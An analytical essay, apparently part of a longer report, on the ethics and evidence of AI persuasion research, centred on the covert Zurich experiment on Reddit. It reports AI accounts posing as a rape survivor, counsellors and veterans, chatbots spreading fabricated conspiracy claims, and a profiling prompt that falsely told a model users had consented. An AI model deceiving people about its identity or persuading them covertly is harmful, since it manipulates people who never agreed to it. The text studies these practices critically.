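To test that, researchers need volunteers who can see what other users appear to think. In *LLMs Among Us* (2024), Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner of the University of Notre Dame ran a private server using Mastodon, a social network that anyone can host. People and AI accounts with invented personas discussed politics there in three rounds of four days each. The volunteers knew that some accounts were bots but not which ones. When the researchers asked them to tell the bots from the people, they were right only 42% of the time. People on an ordinary platform have no reason to look so closely, so they would probably do no better.

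That experiment measured detection, not persuasion. Researchers could measure the effect of a false majority by showing one group of volunteers an argument from a single account, showing another group the same argument spread over twenty accounts, and comparing how much each group is persuaded. They could use Deliberate Lab, the open platform for live experiments with people and AI where Akbulut and colleagues ran their conversations.

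Researchers can also debrief participants better on a mock platform than on a public one, because they know who took part and can show each person which accounts were agents. They would also have to correct falsehoods that one volunteer picked up from an agent and repeated to another in good faith, which requires tracing claims through the whole discussion, not just the agents' posts.

### What researchers tell volunteers beforehand

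Most of these experiments rely on partial disclosure. Volunteers know that they are in a study, but researchers withhold its exact purpose so that the volunteers behave naturally. How much researchers withhold varies widely.

Nature Asia (2025) stated in its press summary of the Lin experiments that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. The instructions in the American experiment, however, described its purpose as seeing how humans and AI interact, and called the AI "neutral and non-judgemental". Unless another part of the procedure corrected this, participants agreed to discuss politics with a neutral AI but were given one that was trying to persuade them.

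The American model also tried to make supporters of the other candidate less likely to vote, for example by suggesting that one vote makes no difference. This had no detectable effect on how likely they said they were to vote, and Lin and colleagues reminded everyone in the debriefing that voting is a crucial right. Still, few people would expect a "neutral" conversation partner to discourage voting, and the researchers left this goal out of the Canadian and Polish experiments.

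Costello and colleagues disclosed more. They did not hide that the other party was an AI, and their consent form warned that information in the study might not be accurate. Belief in the conspiracy theories still rose sharply. Researchers can therefore warn participants and still get a measurable effect, which weakens the case for telling them that a persuader is neutral. The same result shows that a warning does little to protect volunteers, though exactly how much is unknown because every participant received it.

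Consent should also cover what happens to the transcript. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, warn of privacy risks when researchers collect large numbers of conversations containing personal disclosures. Costello and colleagues publicly posted all the conversations from their first experiment online. That helps other scientists check the work, but a person explaining why they half believe a conspiracy theory may reveal more than they intend.

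Participants are free to leave, but those who quit after the persuasion may miss the correction in the debriefing. In the third of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 3.2% of participants, or roughly 650 people, dropped out after being assigned to a group but before the final question. Some had presumably already talked with the model. Researchers can reduce this problem by sending the debriefing to everyone who started.

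### Opposing sides, invented subjects and screening

Lin and colleagues randomly assigned participants to models supporting opposing candidates. This is meant to keep an experiment from favouring one side, but it works only roughly because the models may not be equally persuasive. Taken at face value, the American results amount to about 25 extra intended votes for Harris and 16 for Trump among the 2,306 participants, a tiny imbalance that may be due to chance. Even if balance protects the election, it doesn't protect the volunteers, because a person who changed sides gains nothing from someone else changing in the other direction.

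Invented subjects offer stronger protection. Akbulut and colleagues made up the investment funds and food supplements in their experiments, so nobody could buy a bad product because of the study. But they used real policies, such as farm subsidy reform in India, and none of the election experiments used a fictional or past contest. Using a past election would remove the risk of affecting the result, but participants would already know who had won. Fictional candidates would also remove that risk, but people have no settled opinions of them, so a model could probably shift their preferences more easily than those of voters who have followed a real politician for years.

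Screening can keep out the people a test might hurt most. Costello and colleagues accepted only participants whose belief in their chosen theory was between 25 and 75 out of 100. They did this mainly to compare promoting the theory fairly with refuting it, but it also kept out firm believers, whose belief the conversation could have strengthened.

Susceptibility is harder to screen for. The researchers pooled their four experiments and estimated how much a person's belief in a theory would differ depending on whether it was promoted or refuted. The difference was 17.5 points for the quarter of people who were hardest to sway and 39.1 for the quarter who were easiest. Age, race, religiosity and political identification did not reliably predict who would be swayed. Trust in AI did, so a short question about it would be a better screen than a demographic one. But excluding everyone who trusts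 AI would leave out many of the people a real campaign is most likely to persuade. A compromise is to admit them to milder tests and exclude them from tests that use falsehoods.

### Whether debriefing undoes false beliefs

Much of the case for deceiving volunteers depends on being able to undo the deception afterwards. The best evidence comes from Costello and colleagues, who measured belief a third time after the debriefing. It had two stages:

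1. Participants read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood this.
2. They talked with a new chatbot, which had the full transcript and the first chatbot's instructions, and which rebutted each false claim.

In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its level before the study. In the second, which used the ordinary version of GPT-4o, belief fell by 15.4 points, to about 3 points below its starting level. One participant began 49% confident that the government spreads "chemtrails" to control behaviour, rose to 99% after the conversation and finished at 10%.

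Participants had just learned that the AI had misled them, so some may have lowered their rating because that was plainly the expected answer. A related worry is that people reverse whatever the first chatbot told them, and the last experiment provides some evidence against this. Participants in it who had heard accurate arguments against their theory also had a corrective conversation, and their belief stayed down.

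The main gap is that the researchers took the third measurement straight after the correction, so nobody knows what participants believed a month later. Older research gives some reason for concern. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception*, gave students false scores on a task and then told them that the scores were made up. The students still judged their ability partly by those scores. A fuller debriefing, which also explained how false impressions persist, largely removed the effect.

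The correction may also have missed side effects. In the first experiment, promoting one conspiracy theory slightly raised belief in others that the chatbot had not mentioned, but Costello and colleagues did not measure those other beliefs again after the debriefing. The second chatbot looked for false claims, but a chatbot can also mislead by choosing and arranging true facts, which is why belief rose by 10.7 points even among the most accurate quarter of conversations in the first experiment. A debriefing for such a conversation has to supply the missing context as well as a list of errors.

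Some participants may not accept a correction from a machine. Wardle and colleagues studied transcripts from an earlier experiment in which a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories. They found that some participants dismissed the chatbot as naive or too trusting of official sources, and they warn that such conversations can reinforce a belief. Some participants may react this way even when the average belief falls below its starting level.

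The other studies used more general debriefings. Akbulut and colleagues showed participants a video and required them to pass a comprehension quiz. The quiz tested whether people understood the deception, but not whether their opinions had returned to what they were before. Lin and colleagues explained that the model had tried to persuade participants and pointed them to reliable sources. If this debriefing came at the end of the first session, about a third of the shift in preference persisted after it. If it came after the follow-up, participants went more than a month of the campaign without being debriefed.

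It is unclear what a debriefing should achieve when the subject is political opinion. A changed preference between two candidates cannot be corrected the way a false claim can, and pushing someone back to their old view would be another act of persuasion. The best researchers can do is disclose what the model was meant to achieve, correct its factual errors and let the person decide. They could test how well this works by randomly giving some volunteers a general notice and others a tailored correction, then questioning both groups a month later. Those who got only the notice could then receive the tailored correction.

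### Paid attention and the wider electorate

Critics of these experiments object that volunteers differ from the audience of a real campaign. A commentary from the Science Media Centre in Spain noted that Hackenburg's participants were paid, had given informed consent and received a briefing. A referee in the published peer reviews of Lin's *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025) wrote that people willing to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to new arguments, and that distraction or cynicism might weaken the effect in an actual campaign.

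Hackenburg's participants could stop after two turns and keep their fee, but they went on for seven on average, so payment does not explain all of their attention. Still, Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sustain such conversations outside a survey. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. An influence operation can reach people who don't open a chatbot, because its accounts can join discussions already under way, but there it competes for attention with everything else on the screen.

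A real campaign would therefore probably have smaller effects than these experiments measured. Comparisons within an experiment should be more reliable, because both groups were equally attentive. For example, the instruction to use only accurate claims cut the effect of promoting conspiracy theories by about two-thirds, and distraction would not obviously change that. The ranking of tactics is less certain, because long, fact-filled arguments did best with people who read them, and a short emotional post might do better with people who are scrolling past.

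Volunteers also know that researchers are watching, and may shift their answers toward what they think the researchers want. Costello and colleagues reply that such politeness should have raised participants' willingness to share conspiracy theories as much as their belief in them, and it did not. This evidence is good but not conclusive, because moving a slider is easy, while saying that one would post a conspiracy theory is embarrassing.

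Another objection is that volunteers can agree only to risks to themselves. The people in Lin's experiments were about to vote, and the result would also affect other voters. A few thousand participants were unlikely to change the outcome of a national election, but the risk would be greater in a close local one. Researchers can avoid this risk by waiting until after the vote or using fictional candidates. Similarly, Costello and colleagues had participants write mock posts but not publish them, to avoid adding conspiracy theories to the internet.

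Consent also does not prevent downstream harm. Hackenburg and colleagues used data from tens of thousands of conversations with consenting volunteers to train a second model that picked the most persuasive of several possible replies. With its help, a small model that anyone can download moved opinions by about 9 points instead of about 6, as much as a version of GPT-4o. Someone could later use such a system to target people who never agreed to it.

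## The case for covert tests on live platforms, and the Zurich experiment

Volunteers in a persuasion study know they are being studied, unlike the targets of an influence operation. Supporters of covert field tests think this difference is large enough to justify experiments on people who never agreed to take part.

After their Reddit experiment became public, the University of Zurich researchers argued that experiments with consent cannot show how users behave "when unaware of persuasive attempts", as they would be if a hostile operator targeted them. The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025) carried their statement. Some researchers who work with consenting volunteers accept part of this reasoning. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* cites Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, who study misinformation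 in Ireland and believe some deception is unavoidable because suspicious people respond differently. But they also believe participants must know from the outset that they are in a study.

A live test can also examine defences that a mock platform lacks, such as Reddit's security team, its unpaid moderators and the regular users who might notice that a newcomer writes oddly. Similarly, many companies send their staff fake phishing emails without notice, because staff who expect one look harder. But an employer, unlike researchers on a public forum, can authorise the test.

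Adversaries don't need permission to experiment on the public. The people behind the Iranian accounts that posed as Americans could try messages on a real audience and keep what worked, without debriefing anyone. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), which condemned the Zurich study, considers it likely that companies are running many more unethical AI experiments with less oversight than scientists have. If only defenders refrain from such tests, the people who want to exploit a society's weaknesses will know the most about them, and the society will discover them during an attack.

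Supporters can add that a small test barely changes what users see. The researchers reported that their accounts posted 10 to 15 comments a day in a forum that averaged 7,000.

This is a good argument for some covert tests, but only if there is no other way to get the answer. Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, take that condition from medicine, where researchers sometimes infect healthy volunteers on purpose to test a vaccine. These researchers must show that no other method would give equivalent results, and must document the alternatives that failed. They also use the lowest dose that works, guard against infecting third parties, and infect only volunteers who have consented.

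### What the Zurich researchers did

The researchers chose r/ChangeMyView, the debate forum whose old posts OpenAI also used. It has almost four million users. Posters award a delta (∆) to a reply that changes their view. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers used accounts there to post AI-written replies without disclosing that AI had written them. The Decoder reported that they posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas.

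In *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an extended abstract that they circulated without their names, the researchers describe three kinds of reply:

- For generic replies, the models saw only the title and text of the post.
- For personalised replies, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, as another model had guessed them.
- For community-aligned replies, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o trained on past comments that had earned deltas.

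The process ran as follows:

1. A model discarded posts that could not be answered without knowledge of events after December 2023.
2. The program randomly assigned each remaining post to one of the three kinds of reply, balancing them by topic and readability.
3. For personalised replies, a model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and inferred the five attributes.
4. The models wrote 16 candidate replies.
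5. Another model judged the candidates in a knockout tournament.
6. An account posted the winner after a random delay, usually of about 15 minutes.

The researchers said that one of them reviewed every comment to make sure it was not harmful. Their instructions for the profiling model, quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, falsely said that the users had "provided informed consent" and told the model that it need not worry about ethics or privacy. This was presumably meant to keep the model from refusing.

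Many of the accounts had invented life stories. In a discussion of sexual violence against men, one claimed to have survived statutory rape at 15. Another attacked the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man", and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Others posed as a trauma counsellor, a surrogate mother, doctors, lawyers and veterans.

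Such lies were common. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to classify 1,532 of the comments, which Reddit had allowed the moderators to release. The account claimed an identity or experience of its own in 42.9% of them. Personalising a reply means using what the writer knows about the reader, and an account can personalise a reply or lie about itself without doing the other. The released comments aren't labelled with which of the three kinds of reply they are, so Jaidka and Ahmed could not tell whether personalised replies contained more of the lies.

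The researchers had also changed their plan. In April 2024 they asked a university ethics committee to review four studies on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate. Only one of the studies used chatbots in online forums. The forum's moderators reported in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that the committee had authorised arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised and fine-tuned arguments without consulting it again. If so, nobody outside the team reviewed the profiling of users before it began.

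### What the success rates can and cannot show

The researchers published these results:

| Kind of reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The researchers concluded that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. However, they had randomly assigned posts to different kinds of AI reply, not to AI or human authors. Each AI reply was chosen from 16 drafts and answered a post that a filter had selected, while the human baseline included every direct reply to a post, including hasty ones. The researchers did check that speed did not explain the difference. When they compared the AI with individual users, its personalised replies did better than about 98% of the forum's most successful debaters. The AI therefore probably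 argued better than most people there, but the multiple of three to six is less certain.

The researchers also excluded more than half of their data. They commented on 1,061 posts but dropped the 583 that were later deleted, which left 478. If the three groups were about equal in size, the remaining posts produced roughly 70 deltas, an overall success rate of nearly 15%. If the deleted posts had produced none, the rate across all posts would be below 7%. That is the worst case, and the human figure might also fall if it included deleted posts. But people who delete a post may well differ from those who stay to award a delta.

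The comparison between personalised and generic replies is sounder, because it was randomised. The difference was 1.2 percentage points, but with about 160 posts in each group, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 7 points to a gain of about 10, so they provide no evidence that profiling users helped. Hackenburg and colleagues' much larger experiments with volunteers also found little benefit from using personal information.

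A delta is also a limited measure of persuasion. A poster can award one for a good point and still keep most of their original opinion, and the researchers did not follow up a month later to ask what posters believed. People who post on r/ChangeMyView have invited others to change their minds, so they are an unusual audience even though they did not know about the test. The setting was real, but it was not much like the feeds where most people would encounter an influence operation.

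The researchers also did not report whether comments with an invented identity earned more deltas than comments without one. That was probably the most useful comparison they could have made with their data for people defending against influence operations, since the use of fake people distinguishes these operations from open argument.

The experiment produced some evidence about detection. Users never voiced a suspicion that AI had written the comments, and the researchers inferred that AI botnets could blend into online communities. But Reddit had hidden the posts of 21 of their 34 accounts within two weeks, and a Reddit spokesperson told Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* that the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward. The platform's systems therefore caught most of the accounts, even though human readers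 were fooled. Only a live test could have shown this, although the researchers had not set out to study it. Pursuit's *‘We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person or a program’* asks why Reddit, if it could detect the accounts during the study, waited for the moderators' complaint before banning them.

### Objections and replies

The moderators objected most to the lack of consent. The researchers answered that prior consent was impractical and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. Asking each user would have ruined the test, but the researchers could have asked the moderators in private and left the users unaware. The moderators say they would have refused, which means that the researchers avoided a refusal rather than a practical difficulty. The moderators were not hostile to research in general. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated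 posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, one said that they gladly give data and help to researchers who approach them first, but would not accept anyone actively manipulating members.

The moderators also said the experiment was unnecessary and cited OpenAI's test as the alternative. But that test did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. Christian Tarsney, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, had a better reason for doubting the need. He told The Atlantic, in "The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen" (2025), that laboratory experiments had already found AI to be more persuasive than most people.

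The two sides also disagreed about harm. In its reply to the moderators, the university called the risks minimal, and the researchers said that none of the comments advocated harmful positions. Yet The Decoder found that one account had argued for killing people born with severe disabilities. If a researcher read and approved that comment, the review was a weak safeguard. Casey Fiesler, who studies ethics and online communities at the University of Colorado, considered the deception itself harmful and cited the users' distress as evidence. Logan MacGregor, a moderator who had joined the forum to escape the hostility of other social media, told The Washington Post that he felt violated.

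Some of the harm fell on people the accounts never addressed. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could do its work if they didn't. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research said the experiment also harmed the marginalised groups the accounts had impersonated. It feared that other researchers would suffer too, because companies have used earlier scandals to justify restricting independent studies. One of those scandals was Facebook's 2012 experiment, in which the company altered users' news feeds for a week to see whether happier or sadder posts affected what they wrote. Fiesler thought the Reddit users were angrier than the Facebook users had been because the Zurich experiment "felt a lot more personal".

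Few of these critics reject deception in every case. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told The Washington Post that it can be justified if the research has high social value, but she also considers informed consent a cornerstone of ethical research. Dominique Sprumont, who heads a research ethics commission in the Swiss canton of Vaud, objected more to deliberately breaking a community's rules than to the deception. He also called the scientific quality "more than dubious" and told Swissinfo that "bad science is bad ethics", because if a study cannot answer its question, people bear its risks for nothing.

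The Zurich experiment is in some ways a poor guide to covert testing in general, because much of what people found most offensive was unnecessary. The researchers had to hide from users that a machine was writing, but they did not have to invent a rape survivor, guess anybody's ethnicity or argue about the Middle East. They could have posted only impersonal arguments on trivial subjects, such as whether browsing Reddit is a waste of time, which the accounts also discussed. This would still have used people without their consent, but the dispute would have been only about that.

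### The aftermath

The researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after they had finished collecting data, and asked to debrief the forum. According to The Atlantic, the strength of the moderators' reaction surprised them. The moderators filed a complaint with the university and asked it to apologise, advise against publication and require researchers to get moderators' permission in future. The ethics committee replied that it had given the principal investigator a formal warning and would coordinate with communities before such experiments. It had no power to block publication and did not think the harm justified suppressing the results.

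On 26 April the moderators told the forum's members about the experiment. Two days later Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. Reddit banned all the experiment's accounts. Within days, the researchers decided not to publish, but that did not settle whether other scientists should still use such results. They later gave the forum a full apology and, according to Research Live, permanently stopped using the data. One of them told a colleague that the team had received dozens of death threats.

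It remained unclear who was responsible for the experiment. The university told Swissinfo that the researchers were responsible because the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before starting the experiment. In their abstract, however, the researchers described the study as approved by the university's ethics committee. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling but first had to establish whether to investigate the university or individuals.

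Reddit responded by doing more to verify that users are human, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025). In their June 2026 review of the case, Jaidka and Ahmed listed the bans, the removal of the preprint and the formal warning, but no lawsuit or further penalty.

### Covert designs meant to do less harm

Other researchers have kept some of the secrecy of a live test while exposing fewer people, or exposing them to less. One way is to attack a target they created themselves. In 2018 Jigsaw, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, set up a Russian-language website called "Down With Stalin" and paid a Russian firm about $250 to attack it online for two weeks. Wired reported the following year that the firm had posted 730 tweets from 25 accounts and about 100 comments on forums and blogs.

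Jigsaw owned the target, so no real activist was attacked, and the subject was Stalin rather than a serving politician. Jigsaw learned how little a campaign cost and how a commercial operator ran one, but not whether the posts changed anyone's mind. It also paid the industry it wanted to expose. The design protected bystanders less well than the target. Russians who came across the posts did not know that an American company had paid for them, and Stalin's legacy is still a political subject in Russia.

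The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Riga that is not part of NATO's command, reduced the public's exposure further by buying fake engagement instead of posting arguments. In 2019 its researchers spent €300 on more than 54,000 likes, comments, views and followers across Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube, mostly from Russian sellers. They bought engagement for apolitical posts to avoid disturbing real debates. Four weeks later, about four in five of the purchased interactions were still online. The researchers also reported a sample of the accounts that supplied them to the platforms, and 95% of those accounts were still active three weeks later.

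In a follow-up in 2020 they bought reactions to apolitical posts by two US senators, Chuck Grassley and Chris Murphy, who had agreed to take part. These studies tested the platforms more than the public. They measured the price of a fake like and how long it stays up, which doesn't require persuading anyone. A false count of likes still misleads whoever sees it, but it does less harm on an apolitical post.

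The centre has also deceived people directly. During a military exercise in an allied country, its researchers, acting as the red team, used fake Facebook pages and closed groups to draw soldiers into revealing information. For about $60, they identified about 150 soldiers, located several battalions and got some soldiers to leave their posts. The soldiers did not know about the test, but their own armed forces ran the exercise. This is closer to a company's phishing test than to the Zurich experiment, although an army's permission does not cover soldiers' friends and family, who may appear in the same profiles.

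The centre did not contact anyone for its study *AI in Precision Persuasion*. Haiduchyk, Shevtsov and Bergmanis-Korāts (2024) collected German and Russian posts about farmers' protests and Europe's grain crisis, divided the audience into segments and had models write messages for them. They found that models could write powerful tailored messages even with limited data, and that open models produced malicious content more readily than commercial ones. But they were judging only the text, because the campaign was simulated and had no audience whose opinions they could measure.

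Another approach is to use volunteers who agree to take part but don't know where the persuasion lies. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* used the mildest form of this approach and did not tell volunteers whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The Zurich researchers thought they could hide this only by testing people who had not consented.

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups. In one group, the chatbot spent eight weeks looking for natural openings to argue against the user's position on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The other two groups used an unmodified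 chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. The researchers also treated one survey question as a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month. The open conversation shifted that vote by 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion by 1, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The hidden persuasion had less effect mainly because it lacked opportunities. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage conversations that touched on basic income, 40% of the users in the hidden group never had one.

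This result supports the Zurich researchers' belief that attentive volunteers are a misleading guide to ordinary life. It also undermines their claim that they had to experiment on strangers, because Velez and colleagues concealed the persuasion from people who had signed up to use a research platform. They reduced the political risk by choosing a subject that gets little attention from elected officials and by arguing in both directions, depending on what each user already believed. The design does not cover everything a covert field test could, because a chatbot has to wait for its user to raise a suitable subject, whereas a fake account on Reddit can go straight to a discussion of it. Researchers could adapt the method by recruiting volunteers to a forum for several months and telling them only that some form of influence might occur.

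### Platform rules and the law

Platforms' terms of service forbid most covert tests. Lee said the Zurich experiment broke Reddit's user agreement as well as the forum's rules, and a moderator pointed to Reddit's ban on misleading impersonation. These terms are a contract, so a platform can ban the accounts and may be able to sue, but breaking them is not automatically a crime. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to create fake profiles on job sites to test for discrimination, and a US federal court ruled that violating a site's terms did not in itself break the federal computer hacking law.

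California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity, but only if the aim is to deceive them in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. It would not cover most of the Zurich comments, which were on subjects such as dangerous dogs and housing. The law has no exemption for research, so it could apply to a covert test on voters before an election. However, it defines a bot as an account whose posts are all or nearly all automated, so researchers who approve each message by hand could argue that their accounts are not bots.

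The European Union's AI Act regulates both manipulation and disclosure. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Whether the ban applies to an experiment depends largely on the harm condition. A researcher would argue that changing someone's opinion about dogs is not significant harm, but would find it harder to argue this about changing someone's vote.

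The disclosure duties in Article 50 have applied since August 2026. Providers of AI systems meant to interact with people must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Anyone who uses AI to generate text that informs the public on matters of public interest must disclose that the text is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The Zurich researchers reviewed their comments but posted them under false names, so nobody visibly took responsibility for them.

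Haiduchyk and colleagues warned that the Act exempts open-source systems nobody sells. The exemption does not cover systems under Article 5 or Article 50, so researchers cannot avoid either article by choosing an open model.

The Act exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A university could argue that bots built for one experiment qualify, even if they run on a commercial model. But the exemption may not have been meant for systems that act on an unsuspecting public. A separate exemption, for testing a system before it goes on the market, expressly excludes tests in real-world conditions, and under the Act's preamble, all research should follow recognised ethical standards.

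Even a test that the AI Act exempts must comply with data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives special protection to information about ethnicity and political opinions, two of the five attributes that the Zurich researchers inferred. It allows some processing of such data for research, subject to safeguards, but falsely telling a model that users have consented does not count as a safeguard.

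## What realism adds and what it costs

A covert test that broke no law could still be unjustified if a safer test would have taught researchers the same thing. The dispute over where to test is partly about rights, which experiments can't settle. But each side also makes assumptions about how much researchers learn when they move from a simulated population to volunteers, and from volunteers to an unsuspecting public. Since 2025, several teams have checked those assumptions.

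### How well simulated audiences match people

Simulation has done best at predicting survey experiments. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), which catalogues how researchers validate simulations, includes a project in which GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 such experiments. The predicted effects correlated with those measured in people at about 0.85 to 0.94, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

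Models that imitate particular people have done much worse. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built a "digital twin" of each participant by giving a model that person's answers to over 500 questions. They asked the people and their twins new questions in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. The average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was only 0.20, and it was lower in politics. The twins' answers were no closer to people's actual answers than those of a model given 14 demographic facts about each person, although the twins were somewhat better at capturing differences between people.

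These results are compatible, because a model can predict which message will do better on average without predicting who will respond to it. That may be enough to choose between two messages, but it is a poor basis for deciding which groups need protection. Similarly, *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia and Sharma, 2026) found that simulated respondents did best on questions that most people answer alike, and worst on subjective questions and rare responses.

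Peng's twins also varied less than real people on 154 of the 164 outcomes. In Karpas (2026), *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, a podcast on simulated focus groups, the Yale researcher Claudio Novelli describes this as the "average persona effect", in which models reproduce typical behaviour well but miss the outliers who sway other people. Outliers matter a lot in influence operations, since a tiny share of Twitter users saw most of Russia's posts in 2016. Researchers using a simulated public without such people could misjudge both how far a campaign spreads and whom it affects.

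Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested persuasion directly, using old discussions from r/ChangeMyView. They paired 3,016 replies that had changed the poster's view with replies to the same posts that had not. Eight models, each playing the poster, then judged whether each reply would change their view. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. People were more often persuaded by replies that brought in new material, whereas the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility.

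Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, because whether a particular person changes their mind is partly chance. But the models agreed with one another more than with the humans, so a second model would be a weak check on the first. This matters for simulations such as IO Factory, where a model's rating of each post helps determine how far opinions move.

Real interventions are even harder to predict. Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, simulated two field trials that had promoted COVID-19 vaccination in Ghana and Sweden. In the Swedish data they used for comparison, paying people 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. Four models trained on related trials and surveys predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. When the researchers trained the models on data from a fifth of the trial's participants, the predicted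 vaccination rates became accurate, but the predicted effects were no more accurate than assuming the interventions did nothing.

The same could happen in a simulated influence operation. The baseline run might closely resemble ordinary life on a platform while the measured effect of the campaign is badly wrong. A realistic network does not solve this. Schneider, Tian and Rizoiu (2025), in *Learning to Make Friends*, refer to the backlash against the Zurich experiment and ask whether a simulation could capture users' behaviour without compromising their privacy. Their agents formed networks with some of the properties of real online communities, but agents can have realistic friendships and still be unrealistically easy to persuade.

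*Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025) offers a more encouraging result. It recreated a turnout experiment originally run on 61 million social media users. As in the original, messages showing that a user's peers had voted raised turnout, by 5.6% on average in the simulation, while purely informational messages did little. However, the original was published in 2012, so the model may have learned the result from its training data. Peng and colleagues saw signs of this problem in their twins, which showed a strong default effect (the tendency to stay with a preselected option) in a classic version of the experiment but not in a new one. A fair test of a simulation therefore needs an unpublished result to compare it with.

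### Why persuasion shrinks outside surveys

Simulations that match surveys also share the surveys' weaknesses. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, point out that voters have to receive a message before they can accept it, and that survey participants are paid to receive it. In their first experiment, a chatbot moved opinions on immigration about as much as a video of a human advocate did. Including the cost of getting people's attention, they estimated that a chatbot campaign would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. They still thought traditional campaigns were much easier to expand.

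Velez and colleagues measured the difference within one group of people. Besides the eight weeks of hidden persuasion and the single open conversation about basic income, they ran an intermediate test in which they paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot. For some users, the chatbot had instructions to present social media favourably.

Two further studies examined actual campaigns. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 field experiments on American campaigning with nine new ones. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) linked repeated surveys of 1,496 Americans to the posts in their Twitter feeds during the 2016 campaign.

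| Setting | Study | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Paid conversation with an openly persuasive chatbot | Velez and colleagues | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Paid conversation on a set topic with a slanted chatbot | Velez and colleagues | 0.17 standard deviations |
| Eight weeks of everyday use with hidden persuasion | Velez and colleagues | 0.034 standard deviations |
| Campaign contact before a US general election | Kalla and Broockman | About zero on choice of candidate |
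| Russian accounts on Twitter in 2016 | Eady and colleagues | None detected on opinions or votes |

The subjects and methods differ, so the rows are not strictly comparable, but the effect falls as people become freer to ignore the message. Lack of exposure explains only part of the fall. In the hidden condition, the chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. When Velez and colleagues adjusted for users who never saw the argument, the estimated effect doubled, but only to 0.068. The passages that mentioned basic income were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open condition.

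Timing probably matters too. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while a user in the hidden group might have last seen an argument weeks earlier. Among users whose conversations had offered an opening in the final 24 hours, the effect was 0.099. This comparison was unplanned and does not establish cause, but it suggests that some of the persuasion had worn off.

Eady and colleagues estimated that exposure to the Russian accounts changed the vote for Donald Trump by −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78. Trump's margin in Wisconsin was 0.77 points, so the interval alone does not rule out an effect of that size among Twitter users. But only about 21% of American adults used Twitter, so the effect on the whole electorate would have been much smaller. In the last month of the campaign, users had an average of four posts a day from Russian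 accounts in their feeds, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Trump, saw the most posts from the Russian accounts.

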